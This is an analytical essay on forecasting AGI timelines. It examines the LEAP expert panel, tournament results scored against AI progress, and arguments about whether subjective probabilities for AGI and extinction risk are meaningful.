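*Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Of those from industry, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the US public and to 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

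Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 1.7 million words they wrote in the first three waves to work out why they disagreed. Their professions explained little of the disagreement. When the institute compared professions question by question, 32 of 408 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. So economists don't seem to be much more sceptical than people who work at AI companies.

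Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the total variation:

total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between forecasts

Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of work hours in some year and another thinks 20%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance between their estimates and the variance within each forecast are then both 25, for a total of 50. If the two talked until they agreed on 15% but stayed as unsure as before, half of the total variance would remain.

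### The panel's forecast for AGI

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is an easier milestone than HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It is also easier in most respects than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts.

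Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall probabilities:

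| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The panel's date for a fairly easy version of AGI is therefore about ten years later than the AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI.

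Sarma and colleagues mention an old tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year, and consider it an open question whether recent surveys still show it. The panel's forecast of 2050 was 24 years away. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so it can eventually test whether their forecast moves back as time passes, as it would if they said 2054 in 2030.

The institute has already repeated one question, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Participants answer on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual answers changed much more, but in opposite directions, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Among the participants who answered both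 times, 15% moved up by more than a whole level and 11% moved down by more than a whole level. Some of them must have had good reasons, but some of the movement is probably noise, because so many people moved in opposite directions on the same news.

### A share reported as a probability

In one of its first questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

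Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that this isn't the probability of each scenario. Bouchard noted that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

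A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect on average is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and therefore

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

If she thinks the panel will be unanimous and right, then a = 100%, b = 0 and p is 23%, the same as her answer. If she expects a = 80% and b = 10%, p is 19%. If she expects a = 90% and b = 20%, p is 4%. Someone who gave the most likely share instead of the average would answer b for any p below 50%, so we could not work out p from that answer.

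One LEAP report author defended the format: in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability couldn't be scored, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. That justifies asking the question, but not reporting the answer as a probability. After titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, took up Bouchard's argument, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what the respondents believed. The institute's staff had confused how likely the scenario is with how many panellists will choose it, so some respondents probably did too.

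Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was demanding. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Calling this "slow" might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The report's author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the institute that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The author considered this a special problem with very small probabilities. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the scenario question was free of such effects.

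The AGI question in the eighth wave is better because it asks for a probability, but that probability still combines two judgements. An expert who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and 90% sure that most of the panel would then agree that it exists, should answer 81%.

### What four months of argument did

Before LEAP, the institute had tried to get experts and superforecasters to agree. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to give explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, the experts and superforecasters didn't converge.

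Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timelines results with the institute, gives these medians for AGI, which counts as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |

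For the last row, Hadshar and the institute replaced some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model with the superforecasters' forecasts but kept her estimate of the required computation. Hadshar puts the result from Cotra's own inputs at about 46% by 2050. Using the superforecasters' inputs more than halved this and gave nearly the same answer as asking the superforecasters directly. The milestones differ, so the close match may be luck, but it suggests that the superforecasters and Cotra disagreed partly about ordinary quantities that people can look up a few years later.

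In the teams' written explanations, people with early dates pointed to the latest language models and to the hypothesis that scaling them up would be enough. People with late dates replied that AI researchers had been making failed predictions for about 75 years and that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. One team wrote that the main difference was between "projecting from very recent trends" and "taking the long view". The same choice separates Cotra's model from Davidson's semi-informative priors, and the participants had no new evidence to settle it.

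Some teams also cited the Metaculus forecast and Cotra's recent move to an earlier date as reasons for expecting AGI sooner. That may be sensible, but it means the tournament's forecasts are not independent of Metaculus's or Cotra's.

Soon afterwards, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey that asked about AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had just given for 2050, and the median for experts of all kinds was 25%, down from 45.5%. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because more people answered the follow-up and it defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. But even after four months of discussion, the change of definition affected the forecasts more than the extra twenty years did.

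### Forecasts conditional on a finding

Another way to understand a disagreement is to ask people what evidence would change their minds. In 2025, METR and the institute did this in a pilot study with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants then answered again, assuming various findings had come in.

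| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Between the two rows, the superforecasters' odds rose from 8:92 to 18:82, while the experts' odds hardly changed. The superforecasters' change implies a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so they would treat the finding as moderately strong evidence.

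Conditional answers also have to fit the unconditional ones. For an event A and a finding E,

P(A) = P(A if E) × P(E) + P(A if not E) × (1 − P(E))

A superforecaster who gives the finding a 25% chance must give the acceleration about a 5% chance without it, because 18% × 0.25 + 4.7% × 0.75 is 8%. By the same equation, the experts either were nearly sure that the finding would come in or didn't think it mattered much. METR reports the first attitude towards a different finding. Many participants already expected AI to beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench by 2027, so assuming that it would gave them little new information.

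Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The median superforecaster gave each one less than 0.5% and the median expert more than 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Judging by their explanations, this may be because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects. The medians could easily shift, since there were only 18 participants and some differed by several orders of magnitude. But the pilot identified a measurement, performance on month-long research projects, that might bring the groups' timelines together.

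### Forecasts compared with outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
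| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI researchers in general had made the same mistake. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* wrote that the 2022 respondents expected some milestones to take five years, but ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter suspected that the researchers' better results in the 2016 survey had been luck.

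LEAP's panellists knew about these surprises and still gave low numbers. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The panel's forecast was still too low, but the error was smaller than the percentages make it look.

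The eighth wave is a cleaner test. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

The typical panellist forecast that time horizons would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 8.4 months to the end of the year. That is 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months, which is almost exactly METR's trend since 2019. But time horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and at that rate they would have reached 6.4 hours. The typical panellist therefore forecast as though the faster trend had already ended.

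The experts' longer forecast implied an even sharper slowdown. They gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.4 hours takes 1.23 more doublings, so each doubling would have to take between two and a half and just over three years. Many people probably answered the two questions without comparing them, though there may have been arguments for such a slowdown. A one-line model would have shown them the growth rate they were assuming.

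### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and is a LEAP panellist.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
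| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

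He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, though even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue.

This is an informal review by someone who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose what to compare. But he includes his own mistakes. Three of his formal forecasts were within his stated range, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred.

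Company leaders are harder to score, because they rarely give probabilities or precise definitions. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The rule fits some of their statements better than others. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In May 2025, Dario Amodei said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. So far, AI has had no large effect on employment.

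Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older one. He had also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. On many tests, equal amounts of progress multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points to the score. Starting from 2%, four doublings of the odds bring the score to 25%, and four more bring it to 84%. A forecaster who sees the first doubling raise the score from 2% to about 4%, and adds two points for each later one, will predict 18% instead of 84%.

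Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, and in October that forecast looked on track. The rest of the panel had the same evidence, but its median forecast in May was still close to the old trend.

### The miss in mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The estimate in the 2023 survey was 2050, so researchers had if anything become more sceptical. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

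LEAP's experts were only slightly closer. In August and September 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A forecast of 10% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Todd's own forecast was 7%.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the panel's written explanations, including the arguments that failed. People with low forecasts said that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They thought AI would need new architectures to produce the original ideas that a Millennium problem requires. One doubted that anyone could train a model to surpass human experts, because training requires problems with checkable answers. Many also noted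 that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years.

The last argument comes very close to producing the panel's numbers. If people solve one problem every 25 years, the chance of at least one solution within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, close to the median expert forecasts of 10% and 20%. Nobody has shown that the panellists calculated it this way, but their median forecast implied that, through 2030, AI would contribute to solutions about as often as mathematicians had produced them without it.

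People with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates. They relied on AI's rapid improvement at mathematics and on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive. He expected his company and a team of mathematicians to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within 18 months, and it later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. People with low forecasts rarely mentioned this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although OpenAI solved it first. Still, it is usually wise to distrust a company's claims about its own work. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had also predicted such results in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

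Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's rules as much as views about AI. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many panellists thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so their forecasts for 2027 may still score well, depending on how the institute applies its criteria. Even then, a reader who took their 10% as an estimate of what AI would be able to do would have been misled.

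### How much the scores are worth

Many of these misses share a cause, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. In the tournament, the experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave them. If the outcomes were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI. But all four outcomes came from the rapid improvement of language models. If that was one surprise measured four times, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of about 3. The same applies to Todd's comparison, where the faster trend since 2024 explains many of the errors.

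The choice of questions also affects the results. People design benchmarks to be hard for current AI, so scores start near zero and can exceed forecasts by much more than they can fall short. Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress, though. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast.

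The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 tournament questions. Forecasts about climate technology help explain the difference. Experts in that field expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, but their optimism made them more accurate only on AI. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have had the usual optimism of specialists in a field where it happened to be justified.

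Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The participants' median forecast scored about one standard deviation better than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

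Economic forecasts were more accurate than benchmark forecasts, at least for GDP and employment. This matters for the panel's AGI date because LEAP defines AGI by performance across whole occupations. A panellist can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about 2050 if high scores are slow to lead to useful work. Rapid revenue growth is some evidence against such a delay, since customers don't usually pay for benchmark scores.

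The short-range scores also don't show whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The same problem arises with AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do on less traditional ones, such as the conditional questions in METR's pilot.

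The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which AI experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99/91, or about 1.09.

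## Whether an argument without a model should be given a number

Forecasters gave those answers of 9% and 1% without a model, and nobody can score the answers for years. Some critics think people shouldn't put numbers on such questions at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They object only to using such probabilities in public policy, and accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle.

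### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom. If the restriction rests on a probability, someone has to justify the probability too. They think this can be done only with past frequencies, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives an older example from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums. There are no such records for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but we can't tell from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

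A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed a very large asteroid impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Physics then gives a rough estimate of how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that assume AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, as Cotra's biological anchors do, and consider such assumptions far more tenuous than the physics.

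That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

A good track record could still justify trusting one forecaster over another, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it can't for very small probabilities. If two forecasters knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a probability below 1%, the other would plainly be better. Yet each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

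### How much of this applies to timelines

The problem with track records is much smaller for timeline forecasts, because the probabilities are usually not tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, and another gives them 40%. After about 65 independent questions, the first has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, and agree that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others.

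Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what the milestones mean. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters who want a question that someone can settle often have to choose a narrower milestone than the one people care about.

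Timeline forecasts can also draw on trends, which are a kind of past frequency. METR's data can justify a forecast that the 50% time horizon will pass some length next year, but not the claim that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, or a 20% chance that governments will slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weak against the extrapolated part of a timeline forecast but strong against the thresholds and unmodelled factors.

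The philosopher Nick Bostrom advises forecasters to allow for the chance that their own assessment is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who takes this advice has to guess. Their objection applies fully to timelines, and Lifland's allowance for unknown errors is one such guess. A long record of how far off similar models had been would help, but timeline models have existed for only a few years, and none of the main dates they predict has arrived.

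A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented future. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

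### The case for stating a number

Katja Grace defends her surveys at AI Impacts on similar grounds. Whoever decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already relying on a guess about its benefits and harms. She would prefer a trustworthy model, but without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses. She doesn't want anyone to act on the exact numbers, and she thinks a worrying result should usually lead to more careful analysis.

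This shows that someone has to guess, but not that the guess has to be a number. A minister can fund some preparations because she believes AGI might arrive within a few years. She needs something like a number once the options compete, for example if preparing for 2028 takes money away from preparing for 2040. *Estimation is the best we have* adds that difficulty is a poor reason to avoid estimating a quantity when that quantity is what matters. If the decision depends on when AGI arrives, a minister who refuses to estimate the date will still act as if she had a date in mind.

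Disagreements are also easier to notice when people give numbers. Two people can agree that AGI "could well come soon" when one means a 10% chance and the other means 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example, although they use it for the opposite purpose. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower, and they conclude that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But nobody would have noticed this disagreement if Khan had said only that she was optimistic.

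Scott Alexander argues that even invented numbers can improve a judgement. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013), he describes a student who refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander replies that people can still learn from a made-up 5% that computers rarely break, and that even if the true figure is 20%, they are better off than with no information.

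His second example compares invented numbers with intuition. In a well-known problem, 1% of the women who take a test have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors think that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer. The correct answer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3%. The formula then gives 20%. If she guesses 0.3%, it gives 2.4%. Both guesses are off by a factor of three, but both answers are much closer to the truth than 80%.

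The example works well because the doctor invents only one input and knows that the formula is right. In a timeline model, the forecaster may have to invent several inputs and can't be sure of the formula. Alexander's more modest claim is easier to apply. He recommends made-up models as a second opinion because, although they lack common sense, their mistakes differ from ours. The LEAP panellists could have used one to check their forecasts of time horizons.

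One reader of Alexander's post argued that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to show how the conclusion changes when the numbers do. Another agreed that this would be better but feared that a strict rule would stop people from using numbers at all. A third suggested an easier version, in which people make up the numbers more than once and don't rely on the answer if it changes too much.

### What goes wrong once a number exists

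In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. A year earlier his figure had been 3.38%. His odds had risen about sixfold, so the second decimal place can't mean much. Rounding to 17% or "about one in six" removes the decimals but doesn't tell readers where the number came from. James Goulding, commenting on Alexander's post, pointed out that listeners infer from "a fairly small chance" that the speaker hasn't looked into the matter, whereas "a probability of 0.05" makes them think of a technical manual. Another commenter thought that people should stop making this inference. Alexander agreed with Goulding that forecasters must clearly label made-up numbers as made up.

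However, people often repeat a forecaster's number without its label or caveats. Newspapers, for example, treated the most likely year in *AI 2027* as its median. Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather experts stated the fears directly. That would avoid false precision but bring back the problem of words that mean different things to different people.

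Published numbers can also influence later forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that participants in future tournaments may start from the previous tournament's medians and adjust them slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow without any new evidence, and outsiders would see a growing consensus. Timeline forecasters face the same risk because they read each other's forecasts.

The wording of a question can anchor forecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" question about extinction did. In Grace's surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar has always been at least 5%. She doubts that respondents typed 5% when they meant something tiny, since they could have typed 0% or 1%, and she adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers. This is reasonable evidence that 5% is a sincere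 answer, but the effect of the wording still shows that people can be only weakly committed to such estimates.

Critics of *AI 2027* have also complained that forecasters use the slogan "a bad model is better than no model" to excuse invented inputs, and titotal's objections to that forecast had a similar basis. The slogan is too generous, because forecasters can instead extend a trend by hand, ask a well-informed person, or use a simpler model with fewer guesses. A model with invented inputs is worth having if it does better than these alternatives or reveals a mistake in them. Defenders can fairly reply that *AI 2027* started from real measurements, but those measurements didn't supply the disputed inputs.

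### Karnofsky's two styles of thinking

Alexander's argument assumes that people guess the parts of a question better than the whole. Holden Karnofsky questioned this in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). In sequence thinking, you build one model of the question, make your best guess at each step, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you consider what several perspectives imply and limit the influence of any that are very uncertain.

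His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty. She cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which is easy to reach if the calculation includes trillions of future people. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain, however large the result.

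A forecaster can apply the same rule to a timeline. Suppose she wants the chance of AGI by 2032. Her model gives 90%, a survey gives 20% and a prediction market gives 40%. She thinks the model is fragile, so she gives it 30% of the weight and the other two 35% each. Her answer is 48%, and it would have been 51% if the model had given 99.9%. An argument inside the model can move her much further only if it persuades her that the model is more robust. Karnofsky calls a conclusion robust if it would probably survive more information and more thought.

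Karnofsky defends this approach by arguing that a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation, and that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models. He also doubts that explicit models avoid relying on intuition. The modeller still has to guess the hardest inputs, and he sees no reason to trust those guesses more than an overall impression of the question.

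He expects a calculation with missing steps to favour unusual conclusions too much, and adding those steps to bring it back towards conventional opinion. The timeline models give this mixed support. Corrections to the *AI 2027* model made its dates later, as he expects, but better data on algorithms made the dates from Cotra's approach much earlier, so a forecaster can't assume that correcting unknown errors would lead to a more cautious date.

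The main difficulty with cluster thinking is that other people can't easily argue with it. Karnofsky admits that it leads him to tell people he sees no problem with their reasoning but won't give it much weight. Cluster thinking also favours conventional opinion, which has recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. He concedes that sequence thinking is more transparent, produces more new ideas and leads to deeper understanding. He uses it to explore a question, then makes the final choice with cluster thinking.

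That choice is usually between actions. Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking gives better decisions, not more correct beliefs, and the donor can pick the vaccine charity without estimating how likely space colonisation is. A timeline forecaster has to state a belief. She can also limit the weight she gives fragile arguments, but Karnofsky's case for doing so doesn't show that the resulting probability will be accurate.

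### Splitting a claim into stages

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues against estimating an event's probability by listing the stages it must pass through and multiplying their probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying gives 1/64, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave about 75%.

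The same method can make early AGI look almost impossible. Suppose a sceptic lists eight things that must go right for AGI to arrive by 2032, such as enough chips, enough data and no severe regulation. He gives each one a generous 80%:

0.8^8 = 17%

If he splits each condition in two and gives each half 80%, the answer falls to 0.8^16, or 3%, even though he has learned nothing new about AI. To be consistent, he should have raised each half to 89%, but few people make that adjustment, and those who have read about overconfidence are especially reluctant to go above 90%.

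The multiplication also goes wrong if the conditions tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is generally easy, in which case each condition has a 98% chance, or generally hard, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each condition on its own still has an 80% chance, but the probability that all eight hold is

0.5 × 0.98^8 + 0.5 × 0.62^8 = 44%

Once seven conditions have held, progress is probably easy, and the eighth has a 97% chance of holding. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely update this far when they only imagine the earlier successes. He also warns that there may be other routes to the outcome, which would make some of the listed stages unnecessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Trump, who won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

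Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way, which goes too far. The probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of whether cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's worst example, answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough when estimating later steps. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step, and he says they do much better this way than by guessing the total. Businesses have data on each step, though, which people forecasting AGI mostly lack. A forecaster from the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled on Kaufman's Facebook page that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

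Long lists can mislead in the other direction too. Someone who names ten independent routes to AGI by 2032 and gives each a 10% chance gets an overall probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Similarly, each item added to a list of possible delays can push the forecast date later. Forecasters can check for this by making an overall estimate before splitting it up, and looking for the reason if the two answers differ a lot.

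### What forecasters mean by the "outside view"

Forecasters often defend an overall impression by calling it the outside view. The term originally meant predicting a case from the statistics of similar cases while ignoring its details, and there is good evidence that this helps. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people now used the term for many other things, including extending trends, averaging several methods, trusting surveys, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He listed Cotra's biological anchors model both among the things people called the outside view and among the things they called the inside view.

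Kokotajlo worried that weaker methods gain undeserved credibility by being associated with reference classes. For example, a forecaster might add some years to her estimate "on the outside view" because she thinks people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. But she has chosen the number of years by intuition, and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo did not object to the adjustment, but he wanted her to call it a correction for bias and admit that its size is a guess. He also rejected the argument that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought the lack of past cases was a reason to rely on it less, because the method works best when there are many. Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust AI forecasters far less than he does, make the same point about extinction.

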